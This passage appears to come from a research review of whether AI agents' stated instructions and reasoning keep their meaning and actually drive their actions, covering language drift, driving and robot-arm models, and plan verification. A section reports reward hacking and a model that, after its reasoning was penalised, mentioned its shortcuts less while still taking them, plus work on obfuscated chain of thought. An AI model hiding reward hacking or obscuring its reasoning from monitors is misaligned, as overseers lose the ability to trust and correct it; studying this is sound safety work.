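Reinforcement learning made the agents far better at beating the game's scripted opponents. But a pair whose instructions had become a private code could win just as often, so these win rates don't show whether the instructions kept their meaning. To test that, Jacob and colleagues paired each executor with a controller it had not trained with. In the original game, the new controller had only been trained to imitate people, and in the other variants, it had been trained on a different variant.

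| Unfamiliar controller | Executor trained on one version | The same with three times as many games | Executor trained on three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, original game | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Trained on variant D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained on variant E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Trained on variant F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

The executor trained on three versions won more often with every unfamiliar controller, by 12 to 15 percentage points. Much of that lead probably comes from extra practice, though. The three-version executor had played 15,000 games of each version, or 45,000 in total, while the single-version executor had played 15,000. When both had played 45,000, the lead shrank to between 1.5 and 4.2 points. That is still the direction the theory predicts, but the benefit from variety itself is much smaller than the original lead.

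The drift was also far from total. With the imitation-only controller, even the executor trained on one version won 48.4% of games, compared with 30.3% for the executor that had never had reinforcement learning. Although its responses to the words had changed somewhat, it worked better with a controller that used words as people do. The executors still relied on their instructions. On variant D, the executor trained on three versions won 88.3% of games with a controller that had learned that variant, but 33.2% with one that gave random instructions.

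Jacob and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the unit named in an instruction, such as "build archers", with the unit the executor built. For each unit name, they calculated the probability that the executor would build each kind of unit. The probabilities of building a unit other than the one named added up to 2.98 for the executor trained on the original game alone and 1.98 for the one trained on three versions. Each unit name can contribute at most 1 to the total, so both executors often built something other than what the current instruction named.

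Some of those mismatches may not be drift, because an executor can reasonably keep following an earlier order to build peasants after a new one arrives. The difference between 2.98 and 1.98 is better evidence than either total, since both executors play under the same conditions.

The most specific change in meaning was to "swordman", the game's name for a swordsman. The executor came to treat it as "spearman" more often than it confused other names. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger overall in the original game, so the executor won a little more often when it made the mistake, and training reinforced it.

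This mechanism differs from the one in the signalling game, where swapping the meanings makes no difference to the reward once both players agree. In MiniRTS, the executor gained by correcting a poor order, and two words moved towards one meaning. The theorem's single-number executor cannot represent that change. A second version of the game can still help, simply because the same misreading could lose it. In one of the variants used in training, for example, swordsmen can hurt dragons and spearmen cannot.

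### Does the same happen to reasoning text?

A language model that reasons in writing is both sender and receiver, since it writes the text and then uses it to produce an answer. Developers often train such models by rewarding only a correct final answer. As in the signalling game, this reward doesn't require the words to keep their usual meanings.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved a general version of this. They define the language drift of a model $\pi$ by its distance from $P^{HL}$, the distribution of text that people would write for the same prompt $x$:

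$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P^{HL}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The distance $D_{KL}$ is large when the model assigns very low probability to text that people would often write. Sullivan and Koller proved that reinforcement learning on answers alone puts no limit on this distance, while supervised training on a fixed set of examples does. They also proved that any such limit lowers the highest reward a model could reach, and concluded that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance.

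That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports, because the definition of drift covers more than unreadable text. A model that always wrote the same clear, correct solution would have enormous drift, since it would almost never write the other things people write, including their wrong answers. Sullivan and Koller note that the drift in their last theorem can come entirely from the answers, so the theorem does not show that a model must become harder to read to improve. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that supervised training moved the outputs of 1.5-billion-parameter models further from their starting point than reinforcement learning did, which illustrates how little can be inferred from the distance alone.

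Their experiments measure readability more directly. They trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on school mathematics problems, some by reinforcement learning and some by imitating written solutions. Three other language models then read part of each solution, without seeing the problem, and guessed what answer the trained model had given. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were less accurate when the solutions came from models trained by reinforcement learning, even when the trained models being compared had similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

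Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, whereas the other two had to find new ways of working. This fits the results, but the evidence is limited to three models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and one set of problems. The comparison may also make supervised training look better than it is, because that training taught its models to copy solutions written for people.

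They repeated the test with readers that had gone through the same kind of training from a different random seed, which is much like pairing an executor with an unfamiliar controller. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at reading one another's reasoning than those trained on written solutions, which suggests that each run had drifted differently. If that holds for large models, a developer could not rely on a model from another run to interpret a model's reasoning.

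In one of their examples, a phrase seems to have changed meaning. A Llama model trained by reinforcement learning was solving a problem about grooming a dog, and it wrote about the cost of the dog, which the problem never gave, where it needed the cost of the grooming. With a model this weak, it is hard to tell a new use of a phrase from a mistake. Jacob and colleagues could count which unit the executor built each time in MiniRTS, but there is no such record of what a phrase does inside a chain of thought.

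Larger models sometimes write text that people cannot follow. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by the research organisation METR, with fragments such as "Ear illusions" and "But forging above". They also cite Jose (2025), who found that removing the illegible parts of a model's reasoning made its answers considerably worse, so the model was apparently making some use of them.

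*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) found few such passages in the models it examined. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1 all scored above 99% for legibility, as rated by another language model. These models learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, so such training does not always make the text illegible. But newer models may differ, and a legibility score would miss a change like the one in MiniRTS, where the legible instruction "Build a swordman" produced a spearman.

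Making reasoning readable seems to reduce accuracy in some cases but not in others. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese when it was trained by reinforcement learning, and a reward for keeping to one language made it more readable but somewhat less accurate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model whose language consistency fell to zero when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a reward for consistency restored it with no loss of accuracy. However, a model could keep to one language and still use every word in a new sense.

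### Reasoning that leaves things out

The descriptions can also become less useful if they get vaguer, even when every word keeps its ordinary meaning. If a kitchen robot writes "prepare the tomato" instead of "pick up the knife" and "slice the tomato", a reader can no longer check whether it has planned to get a knife.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to give correct answers on 40 kinds of puzzle. They removed the answer from the model's reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out from the rest, once with the original question and once without. If the two guesses agreed, they counted the reasoning as sufficient by itself. Sufficiency fell during training on 17 of the 40 kinds of puzzle. On one that involved manipulating a matrix, the model became more accurate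 while its reasoning shrank to a general or incomplete plan with no intermediate results.

The likely reason is that the model did not need the text. Yu and colleagues also trained a version to answer directly. It did about as well or better on the tasks where reasoning ended up vague and had little effect on the answer. The reasoning reliably became more sufficient where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

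That last result seems to conflict with Sullivan and Koller's view that drift comes from learning something new, but the two papers use different baselines. Yu and colleagues compared a model with itself before reinforcement learning, while Sullivan and Koller compared it with a model that had imitated written solutions. A model's reasoning could be better than the first baseline and still worse than the second.

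In all these cases the reward ignored the text. A reward that depends on the text can cause omission much more directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61%, but the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

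The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, so the penalty had not stopped the model from taking them. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them.

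The 61% figure measures how often words associated with shortcuts appeared, not how many shortcuts the model mentioned. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the drop in these words would then have come from the model writing about shortcuts more briefly or in less obvious terms.

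Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. Redwood Research, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such incident. Even hiding the reasoning from the reward may not protect it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* explains that a penalty on the final output alone can also affect the reasoning, because innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking output more likely, and training reinforces both.

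Changed meanings and omissions need different tests. If the agent has given words a private meaning, an unfamiliar executor can reveal this by following the instruction in its ordinary sense and doing the wrong thing. Omissions can't be found this way, because the remaining words still have their ordinary meaning. Finding them requires comparing the text with what the agent did, as Google did when it looked for shortcuts in the solutions.

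They also respond differently to training. Human examples give words their ordinary meanings, and a shared executor with varied tasks helps to keep them, but neither makes an agent mention everything it does. Yu and colleagues restored some of the missing content by training on a small set of good reasoning examples before reinforcement learning. They also did so without examples, and without reducing accuracy, by adding a reward for reasoning that affected the model's answer and allowed an outside model to recover it. Google's accidental penalty also influenced what the model wrote, but it encouraged the model to say less rather than to be informative.

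## Do the agent's actions follow the sub-goals it states?

A description can keep its ordinary meaning and still have no effect on what the agent does. Suppose a kitchen robot is told to slice a tomato, and its camera shows a knife beside a whole tomato. The robot generates "pick up the knife" and then picks up the knife. The text may have caused the movement, but a network trained on kitchen demonstrations could also have produced both from the instruction and the image, without using the text to produce the movement.

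If the executor's actions did not depend on the stated sub-goal, planning in words would be pointless. An agent could compare ten sub-goals, correctly predict the result of each and choose the best one, and the executor would still take the same actions.

How easily an executor can ignore the text depends on what else it receives. Sharma and colleagues' executor never receives the goal, so it has to rely on the text. In many recent models, the part that produces actions also receives the instruction and the images, so it can produce actions without using the text.

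### Replacing the text

The direct test is to replace the agent's stated sub-goal, hold everything else fixed and see whether the action changes. If "pick up the knife" is changed to "pick up the tomato" and the agent still reaches for the knife, the sub-goal did not determine the action.

Comparing models trained with and without text does not answer this question. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the reasoning changed driving models' plans very little, whereas removing information about the car's motion and route made the plans much worse. It proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training. But Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that such a comparison does not show whether a model that generates reasoning uses it.

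A replacement test needs a control, because a network may react to any change in its input. Manalu and colleagues edited the text of four driving models and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T,\,a_{\text{self}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},\,a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path the model plans from its own text, $a_T$ is the path after edit $T$, and $D$ is the average distance between two paths. The researchers also blanked the cameras to see how far the path moved without images. The table shows the results in metres for two of the models on the same set of real drives.

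| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Text replaced with filler | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Decision rewritten, such as right for left | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA needs some text to be present, but the text's meaning has little effect on its actions. By contrast, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 drives almost the same way with no text, presumably because the cameras usually lead it to the same decision, but changing the text's meaning does alter its path. The largest effect of such a change is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

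Agreement between the text and the action can be a misleading measure of whether the action follows the text, and would have ranked these models in the opposite order. When AutoVLA's text named a side, its path ended on that side in 66 of 74 scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, the count was 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. That figure may understate Alpamayo's agreement, because a car that nudges left within its lane can still end up further right if the road bends right.

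Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found an even sharper contrast in a driving simulator, where the actions of a model called ORION agreed with its text 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation, but ORION was responding to something in the text other than its meaning. The researchers took text from a moment when ORION had braked and inserted it throughout another drive, which shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. Inserting the same words in shuffled order shortened the distance by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

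Alpamayo 1.5's actions matched its text less often, partly because the text still called for slowing down after the car had already slowed to a crawl. But inserting different text changed its plans in the right direction. Text about a car ahead shortened the distance it planned to travel in two seconds by 0.39 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing, so the insertion procedure itself did not cause these effects.

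The influence of the text also depended on how obvious the obstacle was. Nguyen and colleagues inserted text telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear when there was an obstacle ahead. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for a car blocking the lane. Without the false text it stopped every time, so a model that acts on its reasoning can also act on mistakes in it. The effects would probably be smaller on real roads, because Alpamayo learned from real video and the simulated images may have influenced it less.

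### Functional and faithful reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning, which the agent's actions follow, from functional reasoning, which improves its performance. Text that helps only by giving the network more processing time would be functional but not faithful. A robot that always followed its own bad plans would be reasoning faithfully without performing any better.

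Their strict definition of faithfulness is about what happens when someone overwrites a step. Let $o$ be the observation, $z_1,\dots,z_K$ the steps of reasoning and $a$ the action. For a driving model, the steps are a description of the scene, a reason for the next manoeuvre and the name of the manoeuvre. The reasoning is faithful if, for any step $k$ and any replacement $z_k'$,

$$p\big(a \mid do(z_k=z_k'),\,o,\,z_{<k}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:K}\sim p(\cdot\mid z_k')}\big[p(a\mid z_K)\big]$$

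The left side is how the agent acts after someone overwrites step $k$ but leaves the image and the earlier steps unchanged. The right side is how it would act if it continued reasoning from the new step and based its action only on the last step. If the two are equal, the image and the earlier text affect the action only through that last step. Overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must then produce a right turn, even if the image would have led the car to stay in its lane.

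No useful driving agent could meet this condition literally, because $p(a\mid z_K)$ leaves out the image and the car would have to turn right without seeing where the road goes. A more practical condition would let the image determine how the car turns but not whether it turns. Experiments on existing models measure only how much of the decision passes through the text, which is weaker still.

### Wrong reasoning and wrong instructions for a robot arm

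Among robot models, DeepThinkVLA has the most evidence of this kind. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) built it to control a simulated arm. It generates a short passage that describes the objects and states the immediate goal, then produces ten movements at once. They trained it first on reasoning written by vision-language models and then with reinforcement learning. The reward was for completing the task, with a small addition for correctly formatted text, and did not depend on the text's content.

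Yin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning nevertheless made the reasoning matter. When they changed the conditions of the tasks, the model's success rate fell by 32.0 points before reinforcement learning and by 24.4 points after it. With its reasoning masked, the trained model's success rate fell by 27.7 points under the same changes. So reinforcement learning reduced the drop by 7.6 points, but 4.3 points of that reduction remained when the model could not use its reasoning.

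*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) reports a more revealing test on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks that share one scene and the same objects. The robot may have to turn on the stove, put the bowl on the plate or put the wine bottle on the rack. The image doesn't show which task to do, so the robot needs words to tell them apart.

The agent receives text from two sources, the instruction and its own reasoning. Trinh and colleagues made one or both wrong by changing only the object names. Each condition had 600 episodes, and success always meant completing the original task.

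| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Generated from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 59.3% |

In the last row, the right task appears only in the reasoning. The robot's success rate was 47.8 points higher than in the row above, so its actions clearly depend on that text. But the rate was still 38.0 points below that of the unaltered runs. Before running this condition, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points, on the hypothesis that the reasoning carries nearly all the information about the target. Giving the robot wrong reasoning with a right instruction lowered its success rate by 20.8 points, so it did not simply follow the instruction either.

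The averages hide large differences between tasks. When the instruction was wrong, the right reasoning raised success at turning on the stove from 3.3% to 90.0%, but it raised success at putting the wine bottle on the rack only from 0% to 10.0%.

The 47.8-point gain also combines two changes, since inserting the right reasoning removes the wrong reasoning the model would otherwise have generated. A test with the wrong instruction and no reasoning would separate their effects. The inserted text also had duplicated markers at its start and end, which may have changed the size of the gain but could not have indicated which task the robot should do.

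Trinh and colleagues also looked at five episodes in which the instruction was to turn on the stove but the reasoning had been altered to name a different object. In three, that object was not in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the reasoning named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot moved toward it. In one of these, the altered reasoning ended with "Turn the knob on the cream cheese", and the robot never touched the stove's knob. The robot may fall back on the instruction when it cannot find the object named in its reasoning, but five episodes are too few to establish this.

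### Does correcting the reasoning improve the action?

If an agent's actions depend on its reasoning, it should be possible to improve its behaviour by correcting the reasoning text. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides this possibility into two properties. Correctability is whether bad reasoning can be detected and improved while the model is generating it. Actionability is whether the correction then changes the behaviour in the intended direction.

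They trained a separate model to read the images and the unfinished reasoning and estimate whether the finished text would be correct. When the estimate is too low, their method adjusts the choice of the next token. If $\pi(w\mid s)$ is the policy's own probability for token $w$ after the images and text so far, $s$, the adjusted probability is

$$\pi'(w\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(w\mid s)\,\exp\big\{\beta\,\big(g(s,w)-\bar g\big)\big\}$$

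where $g$ is the estimated log-odds that the text will end up correct, $\bar g$ is its average over the ten likeliest tokens, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose there are only two candidates, "holding" with probability 2/3 and "approaching" with probability 1/3, and the estimate for "approaching" is higher by 0.2. With $\beta=10$, which Karnik and colleagues used for the robot arm, the probability of "approaching" rises to 79%. The policy itself does not change, so any difference in its behaviour must come from the text.

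On DeepThinkVLA, the method made the reasoning much more accurate. As judged by another AI model, claims about whether the robot was holding an object went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, and claims about what to do next went from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the success rate over 1,509 episodes changed little, from 78.86% to 78.26%. The corrections did affect individual episodes, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

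Before correction, the gripper's movements also rarely matched the stated sub-goals. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved in that direction in the next ten steps only 9.0% of the time. It moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and hardly moved in the remaining 76.1%. The lack of movement does not necessarily show a mismatch, because the model may write "grasp the bowl" while the arm is still on its way there. The opposite movements are stronger evidence, especially for stated releases, where the gripper closed 23.7% of the time and opened only 8.7%.

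After correction, the gripper followed the stated intention 14.0% of the time and contradicted it 10.4% of the time. This is a closer match than before, but the gripper moved after almost the same share of intentions as before. The correction may only have made the text a more accurate description of what the gripper was going to do anyway.

The same method worked better on Alpamayo 1.5. The share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, although a second AI judge found a smaller rise on a subset, from 67.8% to 79.5%. Karnik and colleagues then had the model drive through 888 simulated clips based on real drives. On the 300 hardest, the number of clips with collisions fell from 46 (15.33%) to 32 (10.67%).

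The benefit seems to be confined to hard cases. Over all 888 clips, the number with collisions fell only from 144 to 136, so on the easier clips it must have risen slightly, from 98 to 104. The hard clips were those in which the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the human driver's path, and some of those runs would have gone better on a second try by luck. But luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a simpler method, which generated four pieces of reasoning and kept the best, had the same chance to benefit from it and still had 46 collisions on the hard clips.

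The car's speed suggests that the meaning of the corrections affected how it drove. On the hard clips, statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total reduction in speed after them rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. This fits the replacement tests, in which the meaning of the text also affected Alpamayo's path.

However, driving models that reason better do not generally drive better. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked models what caused the car's behavior and what would happen if the scene were different. Across models, accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the paths they planned for the altered scenes.

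### Why the two results on the robot arm differ

The two experiments on DeepThinkVLA seem to conflict, since altering the model's text changed its success rate by tens of percentage points in one, while correcting much of the text had no effect in the other. The most likely explanation is that they changed different parts of the text. Trinh and colleagues changed the names of objects, whereas Karnik and colleagues mostly corrected descriptions of what the robot was holding and what it should do next. The model's object names were already right 94.4% of the time, and Karnik and colleagues' method did not improve them.

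So the executor may use the text mainly to identify the target object. It needs the text less to tell whether the gripper is holding something, because the camera images show that. Other tests by Trinh and colleagues fit this interpretation. Over 40 tasks, swapping object names in the reasoning lowered performance by 8.3 points on average, while shuffling the sentences or reversing words such as "left" and "right" made almost no difference.

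But Karnik and colleagues also found evidence against it when they inverted one kind of claim in the robot's reasoning at a time, over the same 100 episodes. The robot succeeded in 86% of episodes with its original reasoning, 87% with the wrong object identities, 87% with inverted claims about grasping, and 91% with either the next action reversed or no reasoning at all. The confidence interval for the effect of wrong object identities runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7, which is consistent with a modest effect but not with one as large as Trinh and colleagues found on LIBERO-Goal.

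The tasks may explain some of this difference. Karnik and colleagues used LIBERO-Plus, where the scene largely determines what to do in many tasks, and the instruction was always correct. Object names might matter only when the image doesn't make clear which object is the target.

Trinh and colleagues told a large language model to rewrite the reasoning as a plausible but wrong plan that named the wrong target, yet performance fell by only 0.5 points. They suggest that the rewritten text still mentioned objects in the scene, which was enough for the robot. That explanation doesn't fit easily with the stove episodes, in which the robot went wrong precisely when the text named another object in the scene.

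A better test would run all the edits on LIBERO-Goal, from the same starting positions and with the correct instruction. Some runs would replace the target's name with that of another object on the table, and others with that of an absent object. Further runs would invert the claim about grasping or reverse the next action, and a control would reinsert the robot's own text. The experimenter would record which object the hand approached and whether the task succeeded. If object names steer the policy, the hand should go to the wrong object when the text names another object on the table, and the edits about grasping and the next action should have much less effect.

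Repeating the test with the gripper hidden from the cameras would show whether the robot uses the text only for object names or for anything it cannot see. If it uses the text for anything it cannot see, false claims about grasping should start to affect its actions. About 320 episodes per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 97% to 92%, if the episodes were independent.

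### Training for consistency

Foutter and colleagues asked whether better driving comes with better reasoning. They used 200 driving samples to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version planned the more accurate path.

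Steering improved most reliably when the explanation also improved. But the trained model often planned a better path when both explanations were wrong about the scene, and sometimes when its explanation had become worse. When the two explanations were of similar quality, its speed also improved by similar amounts whether or not they fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which seems right because the 200 samples are split into six categories, with few in each. The comparison can show that driving improved without better reasoning, but testing whether the path depended on the text would require replacing it.

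They then tried to strengthen the link by rewarding consistency. Their critic, Pinocchio, is a vision-language model that checks five pairs of items:

- the image and the description of the scene
- the description and the reason for the manoeuvre
- the reason and the named manoeuvre
- the named manoeuvre and the planned path
- the reason and the planned path

Pinocchio learned from judgments by Gemini 3.1 Pro and reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on unseen examples. During training, a driving model received a reward for an accurate path and for each pair that Pinocchio classified as consistent.

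| Training | Fully consistent | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Also rewarded for reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Also rewarded for consistency | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Rewarding consistency made the reasoning and the path match more often but slightly reduced accuracy. Gemini provided the critic's labels and also judged these results, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect both.

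Consistency is necessary for faithfulness because, if each step produces the next, the steps should fit together. A car that plans to yield and then speeds up cannot have acted on its plan in the ordinary sense. Foutter and colleagues prove that faithfulness requires consistency, assuming a perfect judge of consistency and words that keep their ordinary meanings. In the signalling game from the previous section, an executor that had learned the reversed code acted entirely on the messages, yet it would fail every consistency check.

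Consistency between text and actions does not establish faithfulness, because a model can produce the two separately. It might choose a right turn from the image, write a reason for turning right, and then turn right without using what it wrote. Replacing the text with "keep to the lane" would reveal this, because the car would still turn. This model would pass the same consistency checks and earn the same consistency reward as one that acts on its reasoning, so training could produce either.

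Foutter and colleagues looked for a practical benefit by editing hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. The model trained for consistency responded properly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes versus three, too small a difference to show that consistency made the model safer. The test also changed the image rather than the text, so a model could pass by responding to the hazard separately in its words and in its path.

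## How could a plan in the agent's own words be verified?

An executor that follows its sub-goals will carry out a bad plan as readily as a good one. A plan in the agent's own words therefore needs to pass three checks before anyone relies on it, and it can pass any one of them while failing the other two.

A validity check tests whether the steps would reach the goal if each one worked exactly as described. It needs only the plan and some rules about the world, so it can be done before the agent moves. A grounding check tests whether the executor carries out steps as described. It requires running the executor, though not necessarily on the same plan. An execution check tests whether the step the agent just attempted worked. It can't be done in advance, because a gripper that usually holds a knife can still drop it.

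### A plan to slice a heated apple

Sharma and colleagues gave their controller the goal "slice a heated apple". The demonstrations in its training data heat an object only after slicing it, so the controller had to reverse a familiar order. It did, and they count the plan as correctly ordered. The table lists the plan's eight steps, with what each needs beforehand (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). These preconditions and effects are ordinary assumptions about kitchens, and ALFRED's simulator may apply different ones.

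| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the apple | There is an apple | Agent is at the apple |
| 2. Pick up the apple on the counter | Agent is at the apple, hand is empty | Apple is in the hand |
| 3. Go to the microwave | There is a microwave | Agent is at the microwave |
| 4. Open the microwave, put the apple in, shut the door, run it for five seconds | Agent is at the microwave, apple is in the hand | Apple is hot and in the microwave, hand is empty, door is closed |
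| 5. Find the knife | There is a knife | Agent is at the knife |
| 6. Pick up the knife | Agent is at the knife, hand is empty | Knife is in the hand |
| 7. Find the apple | There is an apple | Agent is at the apple |
| 8. Slice the apple that is in the microwave | Agent is at the apple, knife is in the hand, door is open | Apple is sliced |

A checker starts with a list of facts about the kitchen, $s_0$, and updates it one step at a time. Write $\text{pre}(\tau_i)$ for the preconditions of step $i$, $\text{add}(\tau_i)$ for the facts it makes true and $\text{del}(\tau_i)$ for the facts it makes false. Then

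$$s_i=\big(s_{i-1}\setminus \text{del}(\tau_i)\big)\cup \text{add}(\tau_i)\qquad\text{provided that}\qquad \text{pre}(\tau_i)\subseteq s_{i-1}$$

The plan is valid if every step's preconditions hold when the checker reaches it and the final list contains the goal.

Suppose the agent starts with an empty hand and a closed microwave. Step 4 leaves the hot apple inside, the door closed and the hand empty. Steps 5 and 6 put the knife in the hand. No step after step 4 opens the door, so step 8 fails.

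The smallest repair is to insert "open the microwave" between steps 7 and 8. The agent will be holding the knife at that point, but it opened the same door in step 4 while holding the apple, so this should be possible. Every precondition then holds, and the plan ends with a hot, sliced apple.

A person would more likely take the apple out and slice it on the counter. Adding "take the apple out" just before step 8 would fail because the agent's only hand is holding the knife. The agent would have to open the door, take the apple out and put it on the counter before step 6, and step 8 would need new wording.

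Checking only the final list would also miss part of the goal. A plan that sliced the apple and then heated it would end with the same facts. The goal is to slice a heated apple, so a strict checker must also require the apple to be hot when step 8 begins.

### Would the executor open the door anyway?

The plan might work without any repair. An executor that receives "slice the apple that is in the microwave" and an image of a closed microwave could open the door without being told to, as most people would. Reasoning about the text cannot settle whether the executor would do this.

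Another of the controller's plans suggests a different way the slicing plan could fail. Asked to heat two apples, the controller generated "Heat the apple in the microwave" for the first one, then sent the agent to the counter to put the apple down. That only works if heating the apple includes taking it out. For the second apple, the description of heating ends with removing it. If the executor also takes the apple out in step 4 of the slicing plan, the agent will reach the knife holding a hot apple and the plan will fail at step 6, so inserting "open the microwave" before step 8 would not help.

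Sharma and colleagues report the text of these plans but don't report trying to carry them out, so it is unclear which of these outcomes would occur. Their training data gives little reason to expect the helpful outcome, because it contains no demonstrations of slicing something after heating it.

A grounding check could test this directly. The experimenter would put a whole apple in a closed microwave and the knife in the agent's hand, give the executor the last description, and record whether it opens the door. If it never opened the door in 20 varied kitchens, the true rate of opening it would probably be below 14%. A similar test of step 4 would record where the apple and the door end up.

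Whole-task success is a poor substitute for these tests. If the executor failed to shut the microwave in step 4, it would complete the invalid plan, because its mistake would cancel out the error in the plan.

### Translating the plan into a formal language

Programs can reliably check preconditions and effects once they are written in a formal notation. In *TGPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its sub-goals in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation researchers have used for automated planning since the 1990s. The model receives an instruction and a written inventory of the house. It then writes each step both in near-English, such as picking up a numbered tablecloth, and as a formal condition, such as the robot holding that tablecloth. A symbolic planner, a program that searches using fixed rules, then finds actions that make each condition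 true.

Because the formal sub-goals describe states to reach, a plan that leaves out an action isn't necessarily faulty. If the rules covered slicing, the planner could receive "the apple is sliced" while the microwave was closed, and it would add the action that opens the door. The step missing from the heated-apple plan would then not cause a failure.

Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Its reward was zero if the planner left one or more sub-goals unsolved, and otherwise depended on how well the plan met the instruction. They trained a second version the same way to write actions directly. In the table, success combines both criteria. Language models judged whether plans met the instruction, except on the BEHAVIOR-1K household benchmark, which has explicit goals.

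| Tasks | GPT-5, writing actions | Trained model, writing actions | Trained model, writing formal sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, explicit requests | 38.3% | 72.4% | 88.1% |
| Long, explicit requests | 24.6% | 55.4% | 77.3% |
| Vague requests | 9.1% | 44.1% | 70.2% |
| Requests written by people | 21.7% | 54.1% | 73.6% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 35.1% | 54.4% | 70.3% |

The most useful comparison is between the two trained models. The one that left the actions to a symbolic planner scored 16 to 26 points higher, and Liu and colleagues found that the other often chose actions whose requirements weren't met. The comparison with GPT-5 is weaker because GPT-5 ran without extra reasoning.

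A plan that passes the planner may still be pointless. In one example from the paper, the request is to create a classy dinner atmosphere and tidy up afterwards. The first two of the plan's sixteen steps pick up the tablecloth from the dining table and put it back on the same table, and none of the steps puts anything away. The plan passes the planner because every step is feasible, so only the language-model judges can keep such a plan from getting a high score.

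Liu and colleagues also connected their planner to a robot policy in a simulator and tested it on ten new tasks that recombined familiar skills. The plans passed the feasibility check 90% of the time, but the system achieved only 36% task completion, so the feasible plans averaged at most 40%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the executor. The system had a very good execution check, since it read from the simulator whether each action had finished, but detecting a failed step does not give the robot the skill to complete it.

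### Proving that a plan obeys the rules

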